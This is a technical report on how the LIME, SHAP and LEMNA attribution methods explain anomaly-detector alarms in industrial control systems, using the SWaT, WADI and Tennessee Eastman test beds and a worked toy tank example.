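# LIME, SHAP and LEMNA as explanations of anomaly alarms in industrial control systems

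## What does an anomaly detector in an industrial plant report, and what does its alarm leave out?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, actuators, controllers and software that runs a physical process such as water treatment, power generation or chemical production. Attackers who get into one can cause physical damage, so researchers have trained machine-learning models to raise an alarm when the system's data looks abnormal. These models catch many attacks, but an alarm usually shows only that one number has crossed a limit, so an operator may have to check a hundred devices to find the cause.

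LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are three methods for finding out which parts of a model's input led to its output. They were published between 2016 and 2018 and were not designed with industrial plants in mind. Each method repeatedly makes slight changes to the model's input, records how the output changes, and uses the results to score every part of the input. When a method is used to explain a plant alarm, the attacked device should ideally get the highest score. Whether it does depends heavily on the detector that raised the alarm and on how the plant reacts to an attack.

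### Sensors, actuators and false readings

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank, into an electronic value. An actuator turns a command into a physical change, for example by opening a valve or starting a pump. A controller, usually a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), links the two. *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (2019) describes this arrangement as a feedback loop in which sensors send measurements of the process to the controller, the controller decides on an action, and the action changes what the sensors measure next. The readings or commands of one device over time form a signal, which many papers call a feature.

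An attacker on the plant's network can break into this loop. Fung, Zeng and Bauer use a simple model of such an attack in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024). The attacker replaces a signal's true values x(t) with chosen values x′(t) only during some interval. Each such replacement is called a manipulation, and one attack may contain several.

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* how their team attacked it by intercepting data packets and changing the sensor values inside. In one attack, from 12:08 to 12:15, they raised the reading of level sensor LIT-301 to 1,100 millimetres. This reading indicated an overfull tank, so the PLC switched on a pump.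 The real level then dropped below its low mark with the pump still running. Given enough time, this would have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

Only one signal in that attack was false, but the pump's state and the flow downstream of it actually changed. Anyone who looks at the plant's data a few minutes into such an attack finds several signals outside their usual pattern because the plant is responding to the false one. Most of those signals are accurate.

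### From a window of readings to one number

Most of the neural detectors in this field share a design, which Fung and colleagues follow and which runs in five steps.

1. The detector reads an input window: the last 50 time steps of every signal. SWaT records 51 signals once a second, so its window holds 50 × 51 = 2,550 numbers.
2. From the window, the model predicts the value of every signal at the next time step, which makes 51 numbers.
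3. When the real values arrive, the detector subtracts prediction from observation for each signal and squares the difference.
4. It averages the 51 squared errors. This mean squared error is the anomaly score.
5. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

In a plant with only four signals, each scaled so that normal values run from 0 to 1, a detector might be off by 0.9 on the level, 0.4 on a valve, 0.2 on the inflow and 0.1 on a pump. The squared errors are 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, and their average is 0.255. If the threshold is 0.05, the alarm sounds.

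Fung and colleagues trained each model on 80% of the normal records and set the threshold at the 99.95th percentile of its errors on the remaining 20%. One normal time step in 2,000 therefore exceeds the threshold. At one reading a second, that is about 43 seconds a day if later operation resembles the held-back data.

Detectors can use different models and combine prediction errors in different ways. Fung and colleagues used three types of neural network: a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small pattern filters along the time axis, and two recurrent ones (GRU and LSTM), which carry a memory from step to step. Kim, Yun and Kim (2019), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, combined the errors by taking the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers, which gives the largest errors more weight than a plain average does.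 They also trained a separate model for each stage of SWaT, because a single model for the whole plant gave inaccurate results. An alarm from one of these models points to a stage of the plant, but not to a device.

### Why the detector learns only from normal data

This kind of detector is trained only on records of normal operation, which are plentiful in any plant that logs its data. A classifier trained on labelled examples of attacks would be more informative, because it can identify the type of attack. Fung and colleagues reject this approach because attack records from real plants are rare and what a model learns from one attack transfers poorly to others.

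Hand-written rules are another option. An engineer who knows that an open valve and a running pump must produce a flow can write that as a rule, and a violation gives a good idea of where to look. But writing such rules takes a lot of work. Kim and colleagues point out that a plant's control logic is large and that in most cases its vendors do not share it with outsiders.

A detector trained only on normal data responds to anything unfamiliar, whether or not an attack caused it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a tank level that stayed unstable after an attack had ended; a model trained only on normal operation may well flag the recovery too. They also describe a backup pump, P-102, that stayed off throughout SWaT's normal recording. Their model learned to predict "off" for it at all times and could not learn from the data how the backup relates to the main pump.

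### What the average throws away

If the errors in the four-signal plant are rearranged so that the pump is off by 0.9 and the level by 0.1, the average is still 0.255. Any arrangement of the same four errors gives the same score, so the score cannot show which signal produced it. In SWaT, the detector reduces 2,550 numbers to 51, then to one, then to a yes or no.

An article in Communications of the ACM attributes the lack of a location to the "black box" nature of deep neural networks. That is part of the cause, but the averaging would hide the location even if the network were fully transparent.

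The obvious fix is to keep the 51 errors separate and rank the signals by squared error, largest first, a method called raw-error ranking. In the example the order is level, valve, inflow, pump. The ranking takes almost no extra computation, because the detector has already computed the errors. Kravchik and Shabtai worked with a detector of this type in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), and Fung and colleagues credit them with an early test of the ranking on ten SWaT attacks.

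Raw errors are likely to mislead because the signals are connected. First, the plant responds to a false value, and the model's prediction error can be larger for that response than for the false value itself. Second, the model predicts each signal from the recent past of all of them, so a false inflow reading can spoil the prediction for the tank level and produce an error at a level sensor that works perfectly. In the large comparison by Fung and colleagues, the manipulated signal had the highest raw error in fewer than 40% of cases.

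LIME, SHAP and LEMNA give each signal a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output being explained. A signal with a small error of its own can still get a high attribution if its value distorted the predictions for other signals. All three methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the detector's inputs and outputs, not its internal weights.

An attribution explains what the detector reacted to, but the operator wants to know what happened in the plant. A method might correctly report that the detector reacted to the pump when the attacker had manipulated only a sensor. Researchers compare the methods by how well they identify the manipulated devices, which is possible because the people who attacked the test plants recorded which devices they had manipulated.

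### Two ways to grade a ranking

Top-k accuracy is the share of manipulations for which a method ranks the manipulated signal among its top k. Suppose a method is tested on four separate manipulations in a plant with 50 signals, and it ranks the manipulated signal 1st, 4th, 10th and 25th. Its top-1 accuracy is 25%, its top-5 accuracy is 50% and its top-10 accuracy is 75%.

Fung and colleagues proposed a second measure, AvgRank, which is the average position of the manipulated signal, divided by the number of signals. The four positions average 10, so with 50 signals the AvgRank is 0.2. Lower is better. A perfect method would get 0.02 here, and one that ranked the signals at random would get about 0.5. Dividing by the number of signals makes it possible to compare plants of different sizes, but the same AvgRank means more work in a bigger plant. At 0.2, an operator going down the list checks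 about 10 devices in SWaT and about 25 in a plant with 123 signals.

AvgRank and top-k accuracy can disagree. A method that ranked the right signal 10th all four times would also have an AvgRank of 0.2, but its top-5 accuracy would be zero and its top-10 accuracy 100%. Fung and colleagues count each manipulation separately, so if an attacker falsifies two signals, even a perfect ranking gets a top-1 accuracy of 50% on that attack, because only one of the two can come first.

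### The three test beds

SWaT produces about five gallons of filtered water a minute in six stages, each with its own PLC. Raw water enters a tank, receives chemical doses, passes through fine membranes, goes under ultraviolet lamps that destroy leftover chlorine, and then goes through reverse osmosis before storage. For the main dataset, Goh and colleagues ran the plant continuously for 11 days in December 2015, starting from empty tanks. They ran it normally for the first seven days and attacked it during the last four, while a server logged all 51 signals every second. SUTD has released several later recordings, but *DKD-KAN* (2026), a paper on a lightweight intrusion detector, still calls the 2015 version the most commonly studied. Attacks cover 54,621 of the 449,919 seconds in the attack recording, or about 12%.

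The water distribution test bed, WADI, is larger. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page, it has 123 sensors and actuators, and the dataset covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. In 2019 SUTD issued a revised version without the readings from periods when the plant was unstable. This matters for detectors that learn normal behaviour from the normal recording.

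The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulation of a chemical plant whose identity its authors disguised, and control engineers have used it as a practice problem since 1993. Fung and colleagues modified a public simulator so that they could overwrite any one signal during a 40-hour run. They gave each signal four false values, at 2 standard deviations below its normal average and at 2, 3 and 5 above. Of the 100 runs, 11 set off the simulated plant's automatic shutdown, leaving 89.

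The simulator manipulates every signal in the same way, so differences in the results reflect the signals and not an attacker's preferences. In the real plants, the attackers chose their targets and values to cause particular kinds of harm, and the manipulations ranged from 0.06 to 36 standard deviations in SWaT and from 0.5 to 91 in WADI. A manipulation of 0.06 standard deviations leaves the signal at a value it takes on an ordinary day, while one of 91 is large enough to detect without a neural network. The simulated manipulations have no attack plan behind them, and Fung and colleagues present them as statistical anomalies that need not correspond to any attacker's goal.

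### How many attacks does SWaT contain?

Papers on the same 2015 recording give different numbers of attacks, which matters when comparing their results. SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41 attacks. Goh and colleagues report 36, as do Kravchik and Shabtai. Fung and colleagues use 32.

Kim and colleagues explain that five of the 41 entries in the list, numbers 5, 9, 12, 15 and 18, had no physical impact, so no detector could find them in the plant's operating data. The other 36 attacks involve 53 manipulated devices.

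Fung and colleagues do not list the attacks behind their figure of 32, but they probably excluded four that Kim and colleagues describe as leaving no trace. Attack 4 opened a valve that is not in the dataset. Attack 13 did not change the valve it targeted. Attack 14 failed because the tank was already full, and in attack 29 mechanical interlocks kept the pumps from starting. Without these four, 32 remain. The numbering supports the guess. Fung and colleagues give the number 10 to an attack on a conductivity sensor that is number 19 in the original list. It becomes number 10 if these four and the other five excluded entries are removed and the count starts from zero.

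The count of 43 manipulations that Fung and colleagues use for SWaT is harder to reconstruct. Taking those four attacks out of Kim and colleagues' list removes six of the 53 manipulated devices, leaving 47. Fung and colleagues also checked by hand that each manipulation took place as documented and affected the process, which may explain why their count is lower by another four.

The detection rate depends on how many attacks are counted in total. Kim and colleagues detected 29 attacks, which is 81% of 36 but would be 71% of 41 or 91% of 32. Counting seconds instead of attacks would not help much, because by their figures the longest attack lasted 9.5 hours, roughly three-fifths of all the attack time in the recording.

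### A toy tank

Real detectors are too large to follow by hand, so this report uses an invented one with three signals to show exactly what each method does with an alarm.

A tank has a level sensor, an inflow sensor and some pumps that empty it. The signal *d* is the change in level over one time step, *q* is the reading of the inflow sensor, and *p* is the number of running pumps, each of which removes 2 units of water per step. If all the readings are true, the level changes by what flows in minus what the pumps take out, so *d* = *q* − 2*p*. The detector checks this balance and squares the mismatch:

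score = (*d* − *q* + 2*p*)²

It makes one prediction (the level change) and has one error, with no 50-step window and no average over many errors. In normal running, 2 units flow in and one pump removes them.

Now an attacker makes the inflow sensor read 5 while the true inflow stays at 2. The controller responds to the high reading by starting a second pump. The two pumps remove 4 units while only 2 come in, so the actual level falls by 2.

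| Moment | *d* | *q* | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| False reading, before the controller reacts | 0 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Second pump running | −2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The score jumps to 9 as soon as the false reading arrives. The second pump does not change the score, because it lowers both the predicted and the real level change by 2, which leaves the mismatch the same. By the last row all three signals differ from normal, but only *q* is false, so a ranking has to put *q* first to help the operator.

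Ranking by raw error cannot do that here, because the detector computes an error only for the level change, where it predicted +1 and observed −2. An operator who followed that error would inspect the level sensor, which is working correctly.

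## How does LIME score the signals behind an alarm?

Ranking the signals by raw error pointed the tank's operator to a level sensor that was working. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) starts from the detector's inputs instead of its errors.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to explain single predictions of text and image classifiers. Because LIME is model-agnostic, it also works on an anomaly score. A neural network is usually too complicated for a simple formula to imitate everywhere, but a linear formula may do well enough close to one input. LIME fits that formula, called a surrogate model, and uses its coefficients as the attributions.

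### The procedure

For an alarm, LIME runs as follows.

1. Take the input *x* that raised the alarm and make many altered copies *z* of it.
2. Run the detector on every copy and record its output *f*(*z*).
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from *x*.
4. Fit a linear model *g* to the weighted outputs, allowing at most *K* non-zero coefficients.
5. Read off the coefficients as the attributions.

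The weight in step 3 is

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

where *D* is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy identical to the alarm has weight 1. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, and at twice that distance it is 0.02.

The fit in step 4 looks for the linear model with the smallest weighted error:

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

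Here *z*′ is a simplified description of the copy. For text it is a list of ones and zeros showing which words of the original remain. The full objective adds a penalty Ω for complexity:

explanation = the *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity for any model with more than *K* non-zero coefficients, which rules such models out. Finding the exact best model under that limit takes too much computation, so they approximate it by selecting *K* features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then computing their coefficients by least squares. The limit makes an explanation short enough to read but truncates the ranking. With *K* = 10 in a plant of 51 signals, at least 41 signals tie at zero, and the manipulated one may be among them.

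### The tank, by hand

At the alarm, the level change *d* is −2, the inflow reading *q* is 5, the number of pumps *p* is 2 and the score is 9. Moving one signal at a time by 0.1 gives these scores:

| Signal | Score when 0.1 lower | Score when 0.1 higher | Change in score per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level change *d* | 9.61 | 8.41 | −6 |
| Inflow *q* | 8.41 | 9.61 | +6 |
| Pumps *p* | 10.24 | 7.84 | −12 |

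(No plant can run 1.9 pumps, but the detector accepts the number.)

LIME makes copies of the alarm with random noise added to all the signals at once, then uses a regression to separate each signal's effect on the anomaly score. If the noise is symmetric, centred on the alarm and equally large for every signal, the regression coefficients approach the gradient as the number of copies grows. The gradient is the list of slopes of the score at the alarm, one for each signal.

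Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved a general form of this result for a simplified LIME that adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input, weights the noisy copies equally and does not limit the number of coefficients. On average, its coefficients equal the model's gradient averaged over the noisy copies. In the tank, that average equals the gradient at the alarm because the score is a square, so its slopes change at a constant rate.

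The size of the noise therefore does not change the tank's coefficients, but it does change how well the linear model fits. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the linear model accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the score, compared with 75% at a standard deviation of 1 and 25% at 3. The public LIME library reports this share, known as R², with every explanation. R² is worth checking because the ranking alone does not show how well the model fits.

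### Signed or absolute ranking

Sorting the tank's coefficients from highest to lowest gives inflow (+6), level change (−6) and pumps (−12), which correctly puts the falsified inflow sensor first. Sorting by absolute size puts the pumps first and the other two in a tie. An operator using that list would start with the pumps, even though they are following the controller's commands.

Signed ranking works here only because the false reading was too high. If the attacker instead makes the inflow sensor read 0 while the true inflow stays at 2, the mismatch before the controller reacts is 0 − 0 + 2 = 2 and the score is 4. The coefficients are then +4 for level change, −4 for inflow and +8 for pumps, so signed ranking puts the inflow sensor last.

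Ranking signals by the absolute size of their coefficients does no better. The three coefficients in this detector always have sizes in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2, whatever the attacker did, so the pumps come first in every alarm. A coefficient measures how strongly the score reacts to a signal, not how far that signal has moved from normal. The pumps rank first because each one removes two units of water, which was also true before the attack.

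The units also affect the ranking. When the library's source file *lime tabular* fits the surrogate to the values themselves, it divides each signal by its standard deviation in the training records, which multiplies each coefficient by that standard deviation. If level change and inflow have standard deviations of 0.5 and the pumps 0.2, the tank's coefficients become −3, +3 and −2.4. The pumps then drop from first to last in the ranking by absolute value, although the attack and the detector are the same.

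According to its documentation, the public LIME library sorts attributions by absolute value. Fung and colleagues describe sorting attributions in descending order, which is a signed ranking if they keep their signs. They apply LIME to the detector's prediction for the signal with the largest error, not to the anomaly score. A positive coefficient then means that an input raises that prediction, which can make the error larger or smaller. LIME did worse than SHAP and LEMNA in their controlled test, and they left it out of the main comparison.

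### What the public library does by default

The tank calculation used noise centred on the alarm, but the LIME library's version for tabular data works differently by default. It generates 5,000 samples, cuts every continuous column of the training data into quartiles, fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly, and reports at most 10 features.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the sampling. For every signal in every copy, the library picks one of the four bins at random. It then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, using the mean and spread of the training records in that bin. The linear model receives a 1 if the copy's bin is the same as the alarm's and a 0 if it is not, rather than the value itself. The coefficient for inflow therefore shows how much the score changes when inflow is in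 its current quarter of the normal range rather than another.

This works badly for alarms because all the sampled values lie between the lowest and highest training values, which in a plant means normal operation. Of the 5,000 inputs the library sends to the detector, only the alarm itself is abnormal. In the tank, a false inflow of 5 falls in the same top bin as a slightly high but ordinary 2.1. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation between runs. Their proof covers only inputs within the training range, and an attack that moves a sensor 36 standard deviations from its average is well outside that range.

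The closeness weights do not fix this. The library's default width σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and a copy at distance *D* from the alarm gets a weight of exp(−*D*²/2σ²), which falls more slowly with distance than the formula in the original paper. (Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 under the square root, which makes the width slightly larger.) A SWaT input window has 2,550 numbers. If each number has four equally full bins, a random copy falls in a different bin from the alarm for about 1,900 of them and gets a weight of about 0.51. Nearly every copy gets a weight between 0.50 and 0.53, so the result is almost the same as an unweighted fit.

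The library's `sample_around_instance` option centres the noise on the input, as in the tank calculation, but the code checks this option only when binning is off. A user who turns it on and leaves the other defaults alone still gets the quartile bins. If the user turns binning off without turning the option on, the samples centre on the average of the training data. Anyone who wants noise around the alarm therefore has to change both settings. Even then, the size of the noise differs from signal to signal, because the library scales it to each signal's standard deviation in the training records.

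### What the width of the neighbourhood does

In the tank example, the samples centre on normal operation, and only the weights favour those near the alarm. The example assumes no bins, noise of standard deviation 1 on every signal, the library's weight formula and a very large number of samples.

| Kernel width | Level change | Inflow | Pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.8 | +4.8 | −9.6 |
| 1.3 (default for three columns) | −2.2 | +2.2 | −4.5 |
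| 10 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.12 |

The weighted samples are centred between normal running and the alarm, at (σ²μ + *s*²*x*) / (σ² + *s*²), where μ is the training mean, *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, σ is the width and *x* is the alarm (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*). The centre is 37% of the way to the alarm at the default width, but only 1% at a width of 10. At that width the surrogate describes normal running, where the score is at its minimum and hardly changes with any signal.

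The ranking of the signals stays the same in the tank because its score has a simple shape. In a neural network, the signals that matter most near normal operation may differ from those that matter most near the alarm, so the ranking can change too.

Binning adds further problems. In the same paper, Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the function 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, which depends equally strongly on both features. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, only the second disappeared. In an alarm explanation, an operator would see one of two equally important signals drop off the list because of a setting unrelated to the plant.

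That experiment measured closeness by the actual distance between values. The default version counts the signals whose bins differ, and Garreau and von Luxburg show that for a linear model the coefficients then depend on the number of bins but not on the width. They found that going from four bins to five could bring every coefficient close to zero for an input in the middle of the training range. For non-linear models the width matters again, and a coefficient can change from negative to positive as the width grows, which could move a signal from the bottom of a signed ranking to the top.

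With a very small width, only copies in exactly the same bins as the input keep any weight, so the regression has nothing to compare and all its coefficients go to zero. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) saw this with a wine classifier. At a width of 0.1 every attribution was zero, and raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

Researchers disagree about how to choose the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, to avoid those at which coefficients vanish, and consider the default satisfactory. Experiments in *OptiLIME* (2020) found that wider neighbourhoods make explanations more stable but less faithful to the model. *BayLIME* (2020) states that no effective way exists to find the best kernel settings, and *Green LIME* (2025) still lists the choice of width for each input as a critical point. The usual way to tune the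 width is to run LIME repeatedly with different values.

*GLIME* (2023) attributes the problem to LIME's sampling, because most samples are far from the input and weighting cannot make them local. Gaudel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They use the width to control where the samples fall, and they weight all samples equally. As the width shrinks, the resulting coefficients approach the gradient instead of zero. This does not work for models built from decision trees, whose output is flat almost everywhere, so their gradient is zero there.

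There is a stronger case for sampling near the input when LIME explains plant alarms than in most of its other uses, because an alarm is by definition unlike the training data. Sampling a wide neighbourhood around normal operation may give stable results from run to run but describe the detector's behaviour in the wrong region. However, sampling close to the alarm gives at best a good estimate of the gradient. In the tank, the exact gradient ranks the falsified sensor first when its reading is too high and last when it is too low.

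## How does SHAP divide an anomaly score among the signals?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) compares the alarm with normal operation and divides the difference in the detector's output among the signals. Unlike LIME's coefficients, the resulting shares take account of how far each signal has moved from normal. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players.

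### The Shapley value

For an alarm, the players are the signals and the amount to share is the rise in the anomaly score. A coalition *S* is a set of signals that keep their values from the alarm while all the others return to normal values, and *v*(*S*) is the detector's resulting score.

Put the signals in some order, let them join the coalition one at a time, and note how much the score changes as each one joins. The Shapley value of a signal is its average change over all possible orders:

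φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every coalition *S* that does not contain signal *i*, and *n* is the number of signals. The fraction is the share of orderings of the signals in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

For any given *v*, this is the only rule with all of the following properties:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the whole difference between the alarm's score and the normal score.
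- **Symmetry.** Two signals that change the score equally in every coalition get equal values.
- **Dummy.** A signal that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If the score is a sum of parts, a signal's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

Because Shapley values are additive, a signal's share of SWaT's anomaly score is the average of its shares of the 51 squared errors. Lundberg and Lee derive the same Shapley formula from slightly different conditions. One is consistency, which requires that a signal's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the signal contributes as much as before or more, whichever other signals are present.

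The division is unique only for a given *v*, which the rule does not specify. Someone has to decide what it means for a signal to be absent. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, compared several methods based on Shapley values and found that they gave clearly different attributions for the same input, even when computed exactly, because each simulated absence differently.

### Sharing out the tank's score

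The tank's three signals form eight coalitions, from none of the signals (normal running) to all three (the alarm). The detector scores each coalition with (*d* − *q* + 2*p*)².

| Signals with alarm values | *d* | *q* | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Inflow | 0 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Pumps | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Level change | −2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Inflow and pumps | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
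| Inflow and level change | −2 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| Pumps and level change | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All three | −2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The signals can join in six orders. If inflow joins first, the score rises from 0 to 9. If level change joins next, the score rises to 25, and when the pumps join last, it drops back to 9.

| Order of joining | Inflow | Level change | Pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow, level change, pumps | +9 | +16 | −16 |
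| Inflow, pumps, level change | +9 | +8 | −8 |
| Level change, inflow, pumps | +21 | +4 | −16 |
| Level change, pumps, inflow | +9 | +4 | −4 |
| Pumps, inflow, level change | −3 | +8 | +4 |
| Pumps, level change, inflow | +9 | −4 | +4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+9** | **+6** | **−6** |

The three values add up to 9, the score at the alarm. The falsified inflow sensor comes first whether the operator sorts by signed or absolute value. SHAP also handles the low reading that LIME failed on. If the attacker makes the sensor read 0 and the controller has not yet reacted, inflow is the only signal that differs from normal, so it gets the whole score of 4 and the others get zero.

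### Why the pumps get a negative share

The detector squares a mismatch, *d* − *q* + 2*p*, which is 0 in normal running and −3 at the alarm. The inflow reading contributes −3 to the mismatch, the level change −2 and the extra pump +2. When a score is the square of a sum that is normally 0, each signal's Shapley value is its contribution to the sum multiplied by the total. The values are therefore (−3)(−3) = 9 for inflow, (−2)(−3) = 6 for level change and (2)(−3) = −6 for the pumps.

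The pumps' share is negative because the second pump makes the readings less contradictory. A falling level is odd when the inflow sensor reads 5, but less odd with two pumps running than with one.

In the plant, the second pump and the falling level are a single event, and their shares cancel out. SHAP still lists them separately, so the accurate level sensor gets a share two-thirds as large as the false sensor's. If the controller had started two extra pumps, the level would fall by 4 per step and the score would still be 9. The shares would be 12 for level change, 9 for inflow and −12 for the pumps, so the accurate sensor would rank first. In this tank, SHAP ranks the false reading first only while the plant's reaction is smaller than the error in that reading.

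*On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025) reports a related failure in simulations of two statistically dependent sensors, of which only the second was anomalous. In some cases, a test that compared the Shapley value with a threshold wrongly flagged the first sensor, with a probability that approached one as the anomaly grew. A test that used the classifier's output for one sensor at a time needed less computation and kept this error reasonably rare. The result for the threshold test doesn't necessarily apply to a ranking of the sensors. In the tank, a larger false reading also raises the level sensor's share, but the inflow sensor's share grows faster and stays ahead.

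In *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (2020), Takeishi and Kawahara located anomalies better when they treated only positive values as suspicious and ignored negative values of any size. They do not offer this as a general rule. In the tank example, it would correctly remove the pumps from the list of suspicious signals.

### Estimating the values by regression

A plant with 51 signals has 2⁵¹ coalitions, or more than two quadrillion, so nobody can score them all. Lundberg and Lee's solution, Kernel SHAP, turns the calculation into a regression like LIME's. Each coalition becomes a row of ones and zeros, *z*, with a 1 for each signal that keeps its alarm value. Kernel SHAP then fits

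*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ*z*ᵢ

to the detector's scores by weighted least squares. With *M* signals, of which |*z*| are present, the weight of a coalition is

π(*z*) = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, |*z*|) · |*z*| · (*M* − |*z*|) ]

where C(*M*, |*z*|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and no penalty for complexity, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

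The formula gives an infinite weight to the empty coalition and the full one. In practice the software treats them as constraints. φ₀ must equal the score with no signal present, and all the coefficients must add up to the score at the alarm. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, notes that a large constant such as a million can be used instead of an infinite weight.

In the tank, the other six coalitions each have a weight of 1/3, and the constraints are that φ₀ = 0 and the coefficients sum to 9. Least squares then gives 9, 6 and −6, the same values as in the table of orders. The fit is poor. For the pumps alone, the linear formula gives −6 while the detector gives 4, and an anomaly score can never be negative. A poor fit is a reason to distrust LIME's coefficients, but Kernel SHAP's coefficients are still the exact Shapley values.

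LIME gives more weight to copies close to the alarm, whereas the Shapley weight is symmetrical, so a coalition with one signal present counts as much as a coalition with one signal missing. Small and large coalitions get the most weight because they show what a signal does by itself and what happens when it alone is missing.

Kernel SHAP samples coalitions when there are too many to score. The version described in *shapr* draws them in proportion to their weights. With 51 signals, about 23% of the draws would have exactly one signal present or exactly one missing. The result is an estimate with both bias and variance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy. They tested it on decision trees with 10 and 100 inputs, not on neural networks that read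 time series.

According to the SHAP documentation, the library's Kernel SHAP routine has kept only ten features by default since version 0.47.0. This truncates the ranking, as LIME's limit does, so anyone who needs all the signals ranked has to change the setting.

### What the alarm is compared with

The tank calculation used a single normal state, but a plant has many. Kernel SHAP replaces the absent signals with values from background data, a set of normal records that the user supplies. It does this with each record in turn and averages the detector's outputs. The documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference value or a summary made by k-means, which groups similar records and keeps the centre of each group. Fung and colleagues list SHAP as needing no baseline, but the library does not run without background data.

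The choice of background greatly affects how SHAP divides the score. Each of these three backgrounds is a normal state of the tank with a score of 0, and the alarm is the same in every row.

| Background state | *d* | *q* | *p* | Inflow's share | Level change's share | Pumps' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady level, one pump | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | −6 |
| Steady level, two pumps | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
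| Two pumps draining the tank | −2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Each row compares the alarm with a different baseline. Compared with steady running on two pumps, the falling level is the most unusual feature of the alarm, so the level sensor ranks first even though it is accurate. Compared with a tank that two pumps are draining, only the inflow reading is unusual. The draining tank gives the clearest explanation because it matches what was really happening, but an operator would know to choose it only if they already knew the inflow reading was false.

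Merrick and Taly prove that, when SHAP fills in the missing signals without regard to the values of those it keeps, the attribution for a background set is the average of the attributions for its individual records. If half the tank's records come from steady running on one pump and half from steady running on two, inflow and level change each get an attribution of 6. Merrick and Taly recommend reading every attribution as a contrast with a chosen set of reference inputs.

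Their results also show that Kernel SHAP can give a feature little credit when its value is common in the background data. In one example, a model recommends a job applicant only if he is both male and a good lifter, and 90% of the background records are men but only half are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, Kernel SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, although the model treats the two alike. An attacker who opens a valve that is usually open could benefit from the same effect, because the forged value would match most of the background records.

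One possible remedy is to choose background records that resemble the alarm. Takeishi and Kawahara tested this with four detectors on each of six public datasets, none from an industrial plant. They altered one feature of a normal record by one to two standard deviations, or flipped it in the one binary dataset, and averaged 1 divided by the altered feature's rank, so a perfect score is 1. Eight nearest neighbours from the training data scored higher than eight k-means centres in 20 of the 24 combinations of dataset and detector, tied in three and scored lower in one. With one detector on a thyroid dataset, the neighbours raised the score from 0.51 to 0.79. On real anomalies, the neighbours scored higher in only 7 of 16 combinations. However, the features responsible for those anomalies were unknown, so Takeishi and Kawahara used the feature that differed most between normal and anomalous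 records as a stand-in.

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, also matched the background data to each anomaly and cut the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average, though a less variable explanation can still point to the wrong signal.

### Filling in values that fit the signals kept

Kernel SHAP replaces an absent signal without using the values of the remaining signals, as if all the signals were independent. This produced the tank's score of 25, for a level that falls by 2 while 5 units flow in and one pump removes 2. These three readings cannot all be true.

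Conditional filling instead uses only values consistent with the signals kept. If inflow keeps its reading of 5, the other values come from normal records in which inflow was also 5. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values this way and assume independence only as an approximation to simplify computation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that this approximation can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model, and extend Kernel SHAP to handle dependent features.

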